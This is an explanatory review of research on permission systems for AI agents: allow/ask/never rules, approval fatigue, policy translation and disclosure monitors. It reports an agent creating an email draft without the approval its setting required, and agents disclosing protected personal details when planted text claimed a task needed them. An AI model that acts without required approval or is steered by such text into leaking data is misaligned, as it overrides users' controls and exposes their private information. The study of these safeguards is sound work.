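The main danger of learning from examples is that the agent will repeat decisions in which the user shared too much. A recorded "yes" looks the same whether the user thought about it, tapped the button by reflex or wrongly believed the task needed the data. PeopleFinder's users reviewed particular requests and judged the outcomes, but an app that learns from ordinary permission prompts often has only the tap to learn from.

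The usual test of a learning system won't reveal this problem. Wu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches the participant's answer. Their later analyses, apparently including this test, seem to have left out requests for data the task didn't need. If so, the model had no chance to repeat over-permission in the test. If the requests were included, a prediction that copied a participant's mistake was counted as correct.

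Other people's answers may not correct the mistake either. Most participants shared the workspace name when the task didn't need it, so a collaborative filter trained on those answers would recommend sharing it. The language model tended to follow the filter's recommendations even when they were wrong.

ARIEL's voting rule could keep the agent following a preference the user has since changed. Suppose the seller let the agent give three confirmed buyers a phone number, then decided this was unnecessary and refused the fourth. When a fifth buyer asks, the votes are three to one for sharing, so the agent gives out the number without asking the seller. The seller would have to refuse twice more to produce a tie, but the agent no longer asks, so it never records those refusals. Flemings and colleagues mention an alternative, in which the agent asks the user whenever earlier answers conflict.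 For disclosure rules, that seems clearly better than a majority vote.

The damage would grow if the agent stored its own decisions as new examples. One careless approval could then produce dozens of apparent precedents that the user never set.

Learning from examples can make an agent more permissive, but when Groschupp and colleagues added eight of each user's past decisions to the prompt, their models became more cautious. An agent can learn to repeat wrong refusals as well as wrong disclosures. Users are more likely to notice the refusals, since a buyer who receives an unnecessary phone number is unlikely to complain.

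A designer can reduce the risk by choosing examples selectively. The app should store only the user's own decisions, keep one-time approvals separate from standing ones, and give a recent answer more weight than an older answer to the same request. It should also check whether each approved disclosure was necessary for the task. If Marketplace messages were enough to arrange Ben's pickup, the agent shouldn't give Dev a phone number just because Ben got one.

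A written rule should override any pattern the agent finds in the examples. The seller's rule covers Dev's midday visit, so the agent doesn't need to infer an answer from the examples of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Examples are more useful for requests the rule doesn't cover, provided the agent can point to the earlier answer it relied on. ARIEL can do this, so a seller who sees that one careless approval caused a disclosure can delete that approval. An agent trained like the one in *PrivacyAlign* has no single example to delete, because training builds the annotators' judgments into the model.

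## Choosing what to settle in advance and what the agent should ask about

However a user states a rule, its outcome for a request is "allow", "ask" or "never". "Allow" means the agent shares the information without checking with the user, "never" means it withholds the information without checking, and "ask" means it has the user decide at the time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude chatbot offers the same choice for each tool, as "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under the keyboard rule, the outcome for the street address is "never" until the user has confirmed that buyer's pickup, and "allow" after that.

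| Answer | Prompts | Wrong disclosures | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | none | every request the user would have refused | none |
| Ask | one per request | requests the user approves by reflex or mistake | requests the user refuses by mistake or answers too late |
| Never | none | none | every request the user would have approved |

Asking the user avoids both errors only if the user reads the request, knows enough to judge it and answers in time. A seller who is asleep when the agent asks can lose the sale, just as if the agent had refused. Software can reduce the number of prompts by asking only when a model's confidence is low, but then the model's confidence determines which decisions reach the user.

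### One simulated day under three designs

In August 2026 Yan tested what people do with these three answers. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to getting to the airport. The day's task required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven, such as reading the user's recent bank transactions, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

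Thirty-four participants had to approve or refuse every action. For another 44, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically. Yan had assigned the actions to categories beforehand, so software errors in classifying them couldn't affect the results.

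| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). This means that about one more case of overreach out of seven got through per person. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design.

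Standing rules reduced the number of prompts and saved 13 seconds compared with approving everything, but the time difference could easily be due to chance. Participants spent about nine seconds on each prompt and, judging from the totals, about half a minute setting all four rules. Yan expects the time saved to grow with use, since users only set the rules once.

All three groups said they felt in control, and none reported feeling less protected. Their ratings of effort, uncertainty and understanding didn't differ reliably either.

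### Why standing rules let more through

Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules covered 245 cases of overreach, blocking 31 and letting 15 run automatically. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133. They had therefore approved about nine in ten of the 148 cases that went ahead.

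Even people with a clear preference often didn't turn it into a rule. Before the day began, participants answered questions about two concrete examples in each category. In 22 cases, someone in the standing-rule group answered "automatically" to both examples or "never" to both. Only 11 of these preferences became the matching rule, and ten became "ask". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. It may be rational, since people were setting rules without knowing which cases they would cover.

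It is unclear why the standing-rule group approved more. Fatigue probably isn't the reason, because the group with the most prompts approved the least. Part of the difference arises because people who had banned access to private data were never asked about it, so more permissive people answered those prompts. But even counting the actions that were blocked automatically, 60% of all overreach in the standing-rule group went ahead, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The difference also remains after excluding an innocent-looking action that nearly everyone allowed, calling the airport to confirm the flight. Without it, the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%.

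Perhaps writing rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. That would resemble Brandimarte's finding that people reveal more when they control what gets published, but Yan's experiment didn't test this explanation.

The study covered only one scripted day, with no real consequences. Its four categories were coarse, so some people may have chosen "ask" only because they had no narrower rule. Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later added people only to the standing-rule group. The initial sample, with 16 people in that group, shows slightly larger gaps of 25 and 19 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between standing rules and automated review did not. It is therefore still unclear whether rules like these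 protect people less than a model's review.

Only some of the overreach involved giving information to others. The clearest case was a public post saying that the user was travelling. Participants with standing rules approved it 48% of the time when asked, compared with 21% for those asked to approve every action and 30% for those with automated review.

### What firmer rules would have done

We can use Yan's counts to estimate roughly what would have happened if everyone who chose "ask" for a category had chosen "never" or "allow" instead.

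| Category | "Ask" rules | Approved overreach that "never" would have stopped | Required actions that "never" would have put at risk | Refused overreach that "allow" would have let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 23 | 32 | 0 | 14 |
| Spending | 31 | 38 | 31 | 24 |
| Sending or publishing | 31 | 46 | 93 | 16 |
| Deleting | 29 | 17 | 58 | 12 |

For private information, switching to "never" would have stopped 32 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, without hindering the task, because the task needed nothing in that category. This would have raised the share of overreach blocked from 39.6% to 52.7%, close to the figure for automated review. For sending and publishing, the same switch would have stopped 46 cases but could also have blocked 93 required messages, such as telling a roommate about the airport ride.

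Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rules. An agent that prepares a tax return has to read bank records, so a "never" rule would be a nuisance there. Overreach also isn't the same as a wrong disclosure, and some of the 32 approvals may have come from people who welcomed the help.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Most of the newer evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe.

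Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, and the testers were not risking their own code. A home address in a message is also easier to recognise than a dangerous shell command. The rate was strikingly low even at the start. Fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why five in six testers approved the command when they had seen few prompts.

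Fatigue can also lead users to set rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. "Allow Always", the setting in Robb's case, also lets users avoid repeated prompts.

There is also some evidence from real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their records and 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between their first reviews and their latest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the study had no measure of the quality of the agents' code,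 which may have improved, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

People can also review badly when they aren't tired. In Zhang and colleagues' study of draft replies, each participant reviewed only one, but the number whose reply contained at least one harmful item still rose from 71 to 181 out of 300, counting "both look good" as accepting the agent's reply. Yet 63.7% of participants said they would want to review an agent's reply before it went out, which means many people want a safeguard they don't use well.

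In the same study, 15.3% of participants mentioned a privacy concern about such agents before they saw the agent's reply. After they had read the reply and the researchers had listed its sensitive items, 36.7% did. An approval prompt could similarly list what a message gives away, for example "your street address" and "when Sam is home", above the message itself. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether such a list changes what people approve.

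### Turning one answer into a broader rule

An agent that asks once and treats the answer as a rule from then on has to guess which rule the user meant, because one answer fits many. Approval to give Ben the address could become "Ben, for this sale", "any buyer whose pickup I have confirmed" or "any buyer", and the last would let strangers turn up at the door unannounced.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing ways of involving users in decisions about an agent's permissions. They ran six permission assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. One assistant turns a decision about a single case into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, the evaluation showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

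Brigham and colleagues give an example of why this happens. Someone who may or may not be a relative writes to the user's agent asking for the details of a family reunion. The right answer can depend on something only the user knows, so the user's approval of one such request reveals little about whether to approve the next.

The researchers found that, across the six designs, user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security, and AI assistance can reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design did best in every situation. They also concluded that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. Because software simulated the users, these results can't show how often real people would accept an overly broad rule.

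An agent should propose a broader rule and wait for the user to accept it. Michael and Roesner criticise two systems that update their policies after each decision without letting the user prevent or reverse the change. Yan suggests starting narrowly. After several approvals for the same recipient, the agent could offer an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

This works for a courier the seller uses every month, but not for buyers, who change with every sale. For buyers, the agent needs to find out which condition mattered. It could ask about a case where the possible rules would give different results, such as "Should Dev get the address too, even though you haven't confirmed his pickup?" A "no" rules out "any buyer" and leaves the other two rules.

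### Choosing between allow, ask and never

A simple calculation shows when each answer makes sense. Let p be the share of requests in a category that the user would want to refuse. Let W be the harm of a wrong disclosure, R the harm of a wrong refusal and a the cost of answering one prompt. Finally, let m be the share of unwanted requests that the user approves anyway when asked. If the user never refuses a wanted request by mistake, the average cost per request is:

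- allow: pW
- never: (1 − p)R
- ask: a + pmW

For example, a seller might want to refuse 30% of the requests in the category "street address, to any buyer who has agreed a price". If answering a prompt has a penalty of 1, a wrong refusal 100 and a wrong disclosure 300, the average penalty per request is 0.3 × 300 = 90 for "allow" and 0.7 × 100 = 70 for "never". The penalty for "ask" depends on m, the share of unwanted requests that the seller wrongly approves. If m is 50%, the penalty is 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 300 = 46, and "ask" is clearly the best. If m is 90%, the penalty is 82, and "never" is better. These numbers are invented, but the values of m are realistic. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of overreach when asked, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

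Prompting the user is more useful when a category mixes wanted and unwanted requests. When nearly all the requests are wanted, or nearly all are unwanted, a prompt adds work and prevents few errors. Before settling on "ask" for a mixed category, the user should look for a fact that separates the cases. For example, buyers' requests for the street address are mixed, but whether the user has confirmed a pickup separates the wanted requests from the unwanted ones almost perfectly.

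Sensitivity and reversibility both affect W. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether they could undo an agent's action, and a disclosure is very hard to undo. A refusal is usually easier to correct, because the agent can still send the address an hour later. The agent should therefore withhold the information if the user doesn't answer a prompt.

If a user misses many bad requests, a "never" rule is safer than asking when the data is very sensitive and recipients rarely need it, because the term pmW grows with the harm. High sensitivity is therefore not always a reason to ask, though it is often taken as one. Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, which go ahead unless the user cancels. That would suit moving an email to the trash but not sharing an address, because a seller who isn't looking at the phone would disclose it by doing nothing.

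When a request comes up more often, the user spends more time answering prompts, and m probably rises as well. At nine seconds each, 20 prompts a day take three minutes. In Yan's study, setting a rule took about as long as answering one prompt, so a firm rule can save time almost immediately. A rule with a condition takes longer to write, but a seller with many buyers will soon make up the extra time. For requests that come up once or twice a year, "ask" is usually fine.

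For the keyboard sale, these considerations lead to the following answers:

| Request | Harm of a wrong disclosure | Frequency | Wanted or unwanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, to any buyer | slight | many times per sale | nearly always wanted | allow |
| Street address, to a buyer whose pickup the user hasn't confirmed | serious and permanent | several times per sale | nearly always unwanted | never, but give the neighbourhood |
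| Street address, to a buyer whose pickup the user has confirmed | serious and permanent | once per sale | nearly always wanted | allow |
| Street address, to a courier | serious and permanent | rarely | mixed | ask |
| Phone number, to a buyer | moderate and permanent | sometimes | mixed | ask, then propose a rule |
| Door code, to a buyer | serious until someone changes the code | rarely | nearly always unwanted | never |

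The seller still has to decide, once per sale, whether to confirm the pickup. This is a better question than "May I share your address?" because the seller has to think about being at home. Anthropic found a similar contrast among its users, who rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is unsafe, but the high rate suggests they are reading the plans. The confirmation screen also has to show that the buyer will receive the address once the seller confirms. Otherwise the seller may agree to a time without realising that this releases the address, much as Robb agreed to automatic replies.

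Users also need a way to make exceptions to a "never" rule. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. An app can reduce this problem by telling the user what it has withheld and offering a one-time exception that leaves the rule in place. Yan suggests that the setup screen should also show examples of the questions the user would get from an "ask" rule and estimate how many there would be. A seller who saw "about 15 questions per sale" might look for a condition that would make most of them unnecessary.

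## Turning the user's words into rules that software enforces

Once the keyboard seller has decided who may have which information, software has to apply those decisions to everything the agent sends. It can apply a plain-language rule in two ways. A language model can read the rule before each action and judge whether the action complies. Or a model can translate the rule once into a formal version, and an ordinary program can check each action against that version before the agent takes it.

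| | A model judges each action | A program checks a translated rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same request twice | the answer may change | the answer stays the same |
| A case the user didn't foresee | the model applies the general sense of the words | the default applies, which should be refusal |
| A mistake | may affect one decision and not recur | affects every request of that kind until someone corrects the rule |
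| What the user can check beforehand | the words, but not how the model will read them | the rule itself, if the user can understand it |
| "The blue door opposite the bakery" | the model may recognise an address | the program probably misses it |

Deterministic enforcement guarantees that an action fits the stored rule, but not that the rule correctly translates the user's words. If "only after I have confirmed" becomes "only after the buyer has agreed a time", the program will apply the wrong condition every time. But the seller can find the mistake by reading the rule, and only has to correct it once.

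A model's mistakes are harder to find in advance. Thornton and colleagues had models judge 214 disclosures from American court cases on health privacy. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the court-based answer in 87.8% of cases, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. The prompt left out the relevant legal articles, which made the task harder than following a rule the user has stated. The best models did much better in POLAR-Bench, which stated the rule.

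Some systems have a model write new checking code for each request. The code is an ordinary program, but it can differ from one request to the next, so enforcement isn't deterministic here either.

### Twenty-one proposed systems and five products

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and early summer 2026, that let individual users have their own permissions for an agent. They sorted the systems by how users specify a rule, how the system turns that into an internal rule, and how it enforces the internal rule. Some systems use more than one method, so they appear more than once in the same table row.

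| Step | Methods, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Specification | ordinary language (6), fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never" (5), security labels such as "private" and "public" (3), structured rules (2), program code (1), no way for the user to state a rule (5) |
| Derivation | the system uses the user's rule as it stands (9), a model predicts the rule from the request or other context (7), a model translates the user's rule (4), a fixed procedure translates it (2), no translation (1) |
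| Enforcement | a program checks (12), the user decides each time (3), a model judges (3), a model writes checking code for each request (3), a model writes checking code once (1), the tool's developer supplies the check (1), the system relies on the agent to comply (1) |

Three aims recur in these proposals. Twelve systems keep the user's effort low, eleven express rules in a formal language or logic, and twelve enforce rules deterministically. Five of the low-effort systems also enforce rules deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the 21 systems achieves all three aims, and that AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest.

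The paper's own lists suggest one exception. FORGE appears under all three aims because users write its rules in ordinary language, a model translates them into a formal language, and a program enforces them. The paper doesn't explain why FORGE fails to qualify. The combination is rare, but it may exist. None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

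The researchers also tried five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that involved a permission, and users couldn't give it in advance. Codex offered the option of having a model review actions automatically instead. This option was off by default and, once turned on, applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the model review calendar entries while personally approving messages.

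ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although the same action needed approval in chat mode.

With its "Needs approval" setting selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The draft wasn't sent, so no outsider learned anything from it. But a user who picks "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked, and the only stricter setting was to block the tool.

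These findings describe the products in mid-2026 and can quickly become outdated. Yan, citing documentation from August, says Codex combines approval prompts with fixed policies and an operating-system sandbox, which restricts what its commands can reach. In Claude Code, which wasn't among the five products, the application itself enforced rules for particular tools, commands, file paths and websites. So coding agents offered some deterministic controls by then, but their rules use technical terms that a keyboard seller is unlikely to know.

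### From a sentence to a permission in AC4A

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a system that takes a user from an ordinary sentence to a permission that a program can check. Their calendar example works like this:

1. **The developer arranges the data in a tree.** A calendar has years, which contain months, which contain days. Permission for a month covers every day in it.
2. **The user writes a sentence,** such as "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule".
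3. **A language model translates it** into a place in the tree and an action, here `Year(2026)::Month(July)` and `read`.
4. **The user reviews the permission,** changes it if necessary and adds it to the active ones. AC4A can also display active permissions as English sentences.
5. **AC4A intercepts each call the agent makes.** Code from the calendar's developer works out which permissions the call needs.
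6. **A program subtracts the permissions the user has granted.** If any need remains, the call fails.

In a demonstration of AC4A, an agent with permission to read the user's June calendar could check that month's appointments, but it couldn't read July's or add an event in June. It also needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the user's credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used a browser, where AC4A covered the parts of the page the agent wasn't allowed to see.

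Sharma and Grossman created the permissions for these demonstrations by hand and deliberately triggered requests that AC4A should block. The demonstrations show that enforcement works in these cases but don't measure how often the model translates a sentence correctly.

To write the keyboard rule in AC4A, a developer could build a tree that runs from the sale to its buyers, and from each buyer to the details that buyer might receive. The action would be `disclose`. A question mark stands for any value.

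```text
Active from the start:
  Sale(keyboard)::Buyer(?)::Neighbourhood(?)     disclose

Added once the user has confirmed Ben's pickup:
  Sale(keyboard)::Buyer(Ben)::StreetAddress(?)   disclose
```

Much of the full rule doesn't survive the translation:

| Part of the user's rule | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Any buyer may have the neighbourhood | kept |
| Only this buyer may have the street address | kept, because the tree separates buyers |
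| Only after I have confirmed the pickup | **lost**: a permission can't contain a condition, so the user or the app must add it at the right moment |
| Before that, give the neighbourhood | **partly lost**: the agent may give it, but nothing makes the agent offer it after a refusal |
| To collect the keyboard | **lost**: Ben can get the address again to arrange a refund |
| Until the buyer collects or someone cancels | **lost**: the permission lasts until someone removes it |

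The app could add Ben's permission when the seller taps "confirm" and remove it after the pickup. This would work, but the most important condition would be in the app's code, where the seller can't review it. Sharma and Grossman plan to add comparisons, so that a rule could, for example, allow a checkout only below $200. Cedar can already express both the price limit and the confirmation.

The tree can also make a permission broader than the user realises. Suppose the model translates "Ben can have my details" as permission for everything under `Buyer(Ben)`. If the developer later adds door codes to that part of the tree, Ben's permission covers them too, without the seller approving the change.

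AC4A also relies on the developer's description of what each call needs. If the description omits that a delivery-quote tool sends the address to a courier company, AC4A will let the call through.

### How often translations go wrong

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that translates written requirements into Cedar policies. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the requirements in small pieces before a model writes the policy.

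The reviewer first approves the vocabulary, meaning the facts that the policy can refer to. In one example, a musician lets band members download an unreleased album. If the vocabulary contains only a role called "band member", members of any band can download it. A keyboard seller would have the same problem with a role called "confirmed buyer", which could include someone who bought a bicycle last month. The vocabulary needs to link each confirmation to a particular sale.

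The reviewer then sees each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from. If the requirements don't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts the reviewer to decide. For the keyboard rule, the reviewer would decide whether anyone besides a confirmed buyer, such as a courier, may have the address.

AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate a floor, the set of requests a policy must allow, and a ceiling, the set of all requests it may allow. A model writes a policy, and Cedar's analysis tool checks it against both limits for every possible request. If the policy leaves out the seller's confirmation, the tool could return a counterexample in which an unconfirmed buyer gets the address. The model then tries again, up to 20 times by default.

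Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct translation by the same model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 requirements with known correct policies. They counted a policy as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the known correct one.

| Result | Direct translation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct policy | 132 | 178 |
| Wrong policy | 68 | 19 |
| No policy | 0 | 3 |

All 19 of AutoCedar's wrong policies passed its checks because the approved floor (what the policy must allow) or ceiling (the most it may allow) was itself wrong. In 16 cases, the floor required the policy to allow something it should have refused. In two, the ceiling was too strict, and in one, both limits were wrong. Most of these errors therefore lead to the disclosure of information that should be withheld.

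Real users may have more trouble because the test requirements were more explicit than ordinary documents. A model had rewritten structured specifications to produce them. Vatsa and colleagues also haven't tested how well people review the pieces. A careful seller might catch a missing confirmation that a model overlooked, but might also approve the twentieth condition without reading it.

Direct translation did much worse on a harder test in *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for at least 97% of 375 scenarios, but their policies met the full requirement in only 34% and 31% of them. A policy could pass most of its checks and still fail because of one exception. For example, one requirement let finance managers pay invoices only during business hours. The invoices also had to be approved, unless the manager was on the company network. If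 a policy puts the network exception in a separate rule without the time limit, managers on that network can also pay invoices at night.

The best model Zhou and colleagues trained for the task succeeded in 48% of scenarios. AutoCedar generated the test's checks, so faulty checks may explain some of the failures, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. The scenarios combine several organisational rules. A keyboard seller's rule is shorter, but "only after I have confirmed, unless it's a friend" creates the same kind of problem.

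Results from other translation systems depend heavily on the task and the scoring. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) reports accuracy between 24.2% and 96.9% for different models translating help-desk requests into permission changes. Accuracy fell as the wording became more abstract. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model drafts an intermediate version and a fixed program converts it into the final policy. The results were faithful to 95.7% of 714 sentences, but only 30% to 64% matched the human annotation exactly, because the same meaning can often be written in several ways.

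General consistency checks are a poor substitute for review. The same paper describes an experiment with an earlier system, in which researchers put errors into correct policies. Five automatic tests for problems such as duplicate rules and direct contradictions caught only 9.2% of the errors. Tests like these wouldn't flag a rule that gives every buyer the address, because the rule doesn't contradict anything.

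### Sorting tools into the user's categories

Even a correctly translated rule has to apply to the right tools. A user who writes "never send my information without asking" doesn't know which of an agent's hundreds of tools send information. Yan built a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to label each tool based on its name, description and input format. The labels record what the tool can do, what sensitive data it handles and whether it affects anyone besides the user. The proxy stores the labels and checks them against the user's "allow", "ask" and "never" rules. If several rules match, it applies the strictest.

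To test the classifier, three people independently labelled 120 tools. Their labels agreed closely (0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement). Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the classifier's instructions and tested it on the other 100.

| What the classifier had to match | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The main action | 90.0% |
| Every action label | 69.0% |
| Sensitive data | 77.8% |
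| Effects on others | 86.9% |

The difference between 90% and 69% matters because many tools do more than one thing. A delivery-quote tool mainly looks up a price, but it also sends an address to a company. If the classifier misses the second action, a rule about sending won't apply.

The labels also varied between runs. Yan selected ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and classified each ten times. The clear tools always got the same labels, but the action labels for five of the difficult ones changed. Storing the labels makes the proxy consistent afterwards, but its decisions then depend on which run's labels it stored.

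Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the classifier had low confidence reduced the misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so the classifier made most of its mistakes above it.

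The 120 tools deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes cases, so the error rate may be lower for an ordinary collection. Yan still considers the classifier too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. A person could check the stored labels before any rule relies on them, as Yan did for the 18 actions in the user study. Even checked labels describe only what a tool can do in general, so a messaging tool has the label "send" whether a message contains the street address or only "see you at six".

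### Permission to read and permission to pass on

An agent may need the street address to compare couriers or to answer a buyer whose pickup the seller has confirmed, but that doesn't permit it to put the address in every message. Dong and colleagues separate access to information from permission to transmit it. Whether the agent may transmit something depends on the information, its source, the purpose, the recipient and the field that would contain it.

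Most agent permissions determine whether an agent may read a file or use a tool, but not which parts of the file it may pass to the tool. A seller who lets the agent read their profile and contact couriers is in effect letting the agent decide which details from the profile to share with the couriers.

In the 120 trials by Dong and colleagues, the agent could see an invented person's age, gender, income and occupation while it prepared a product offer. Most of the trials also included outside text claiming that the offer required these details. An attacker can use such text to steer a model, but not a program that checks recorded facts. With no privacy instruction, the agents included protected details in 67% of trials. This fell to 47% when the instruction named the four forbidden details, and to 27% when it also specified the purpose and recipient and took priority over other text.

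When an agent disclosed anything, it included 3.25 of the four details on average. These disclosures were hard to notice from the agent's replies. The two DeepSeek models leaked details in 26 trials, but their replies never contained the wording about exceptions that the researchers had searched for. To find such disclosures, software has to inspect what the agent enters into the tool.

Dong and colleagues built a monitor that does this after the agent has prepared a call and before the tool runs. The monitor gets the recipient and the permitted fields from the tool's registration, and the purpose from the current task, so the agent can't change them by describing them differently. It compares every value in the call with the protected information. Depending on the policy, it can block the call, ask the user, remove the value or replace it. The user's approval applies only to that exact call,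 whereas "Allow Always" covered messages that Robb had never seen.

In a small test, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. The test replayed prepared calls from 12 invented sessions, so it confirms that the monitor follows its rules but doesn't measure how many disclosures the monitor would catch in real use.

### Checking before the agent reads

Privacy Conductor, the clinic system by Thornton and colleagues, enforces the rule earlier, when an assistant retrieves documents. A search first returns only the identifiers of possibly relevant documents. The gate checks those documents' labels before the system fetches the permitted ones and adds them to the model's prompt. The order matters because even a ranking of forbidden documents could reveal something about their contents.

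The wording of a request doesn't affect the gate, and the assistant has exactly the same access as the person it is answering. In the keyboard sale, an agent could retrieve the street address when replying to Ben, whose pickup the seller has confirmed, but not when replying to Dev, whose pickup the seller hasn't confirmed.

Once the agent has read an address for Ben, the gate still can't stop it from repeating that address to Dev. A designer could reduce this risk by giving each buyer a separate conversation with no shared memory. The agent's work for the seller, such as comparing couriers, would need its own conversation too.

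If labels apply only to whole documents, the gate must release or withhold an entire receipt, even when it contains both the price of the keyboard and the seller's address. To share only the price, the seller's app would have to store the two facts separately or produce a copy of the receipt without the address.

A check at retrieval suits information the agent doesn't need for the current conversation. The monitor's later check suits information the agent needs for one recipient but mustn't give to another. The keyboard sale needs both checks, because the agent never needs the flatmate's schedule but eventually needs the address.

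### Paraphrases and inferences

All these programs work best when information has a recognisable value, a label or its own field. The monitor by Dong and colleagues can detect an exact address, and also values derived from protected information if the developer has registered how to calculate them. A developer could register an address's postcode and map coordinates, but not every description that might reveal the location, such as a mention of a blue door or a nearby bakery.

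The recipient may also work out something the agent never stated, and the agent may work out something it isn't allowed to read. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that may read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an appointment is marked "weekly", the agent can infer when the next one is.

Dong and colleagues looked for a related effect by changing only the invented person's income, which the agent wasn't allowed to use. The product tier never changed across 60 calls by the two DeepSeek models, so there was no sign that income influenced it. When the policy allowed the agents to choose a tier by income, they always did, so the test could have detected an influence. This is reassuring about one narrow kind of inference, but the test didn't cover conversations in which a buyer asks a series of questions.

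After the program has approved a message, a language model can check it for paraphrases and hints. The model should be able to block the message or pass it to the user, but not to approve anything the program has refused. Its mistakes can then cause unnecessary prompts and wrong refusals, or let a hint through, but can't override the written rule.

The designer can also restrict what the agent writes during the riskiest part of a conversation. Before the seller confirms a pickup, the agent could answer questions about the location only with a fixed reply, telling the buyer the neighbourhood and that the address will follow. This makes the agent less flexible, and the seller still has to read the reply before using it, because a template can itself include private information. The one in Robb's case contained his home address.

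## Testing, changing and withdrawing rules

A seller can read a reply template before using it, but the agent writes most of its messages during conversations the seller isn't watching. The seller can try the rules on sample requests beforehand to see what they will allow.

### Trying the rules on sample requests

1. **Collect requests.** Past sales are the best source. The sample should include form fields and tool inputs as well as buyers' questions, along with the facts the rules depend on, such as whether the user had confirmed the pickup.
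2. **Have the user label each request** as "share" or "withhold" without seeing the rules. A user who can see the rules may label what they allow instead of what the user wants.
3. **Run the rules** on the same requests and check what the agent would have sent.
4. **Count wrong disclosures and wrong refusals separately.**

Suppose the sample contains 20 requests for the street address. The user would grant 8 and refuse 12.

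| User's label | Rules shared | Rules withheld | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share (8) | 7 | 1 | wrong refusals: 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Withhold (12) | 3 | 9 | wrong disclosures: 3/12 = 25% |

The rules gave the right answer for 16 of the 20 requests (80%), but they let a quarter of the unwanted requests succeed. The denominator also matters when comparing results. Groschupp and colleagues counted wrong disclosures as a share of all requests, which would give 3/20 = 15% here.

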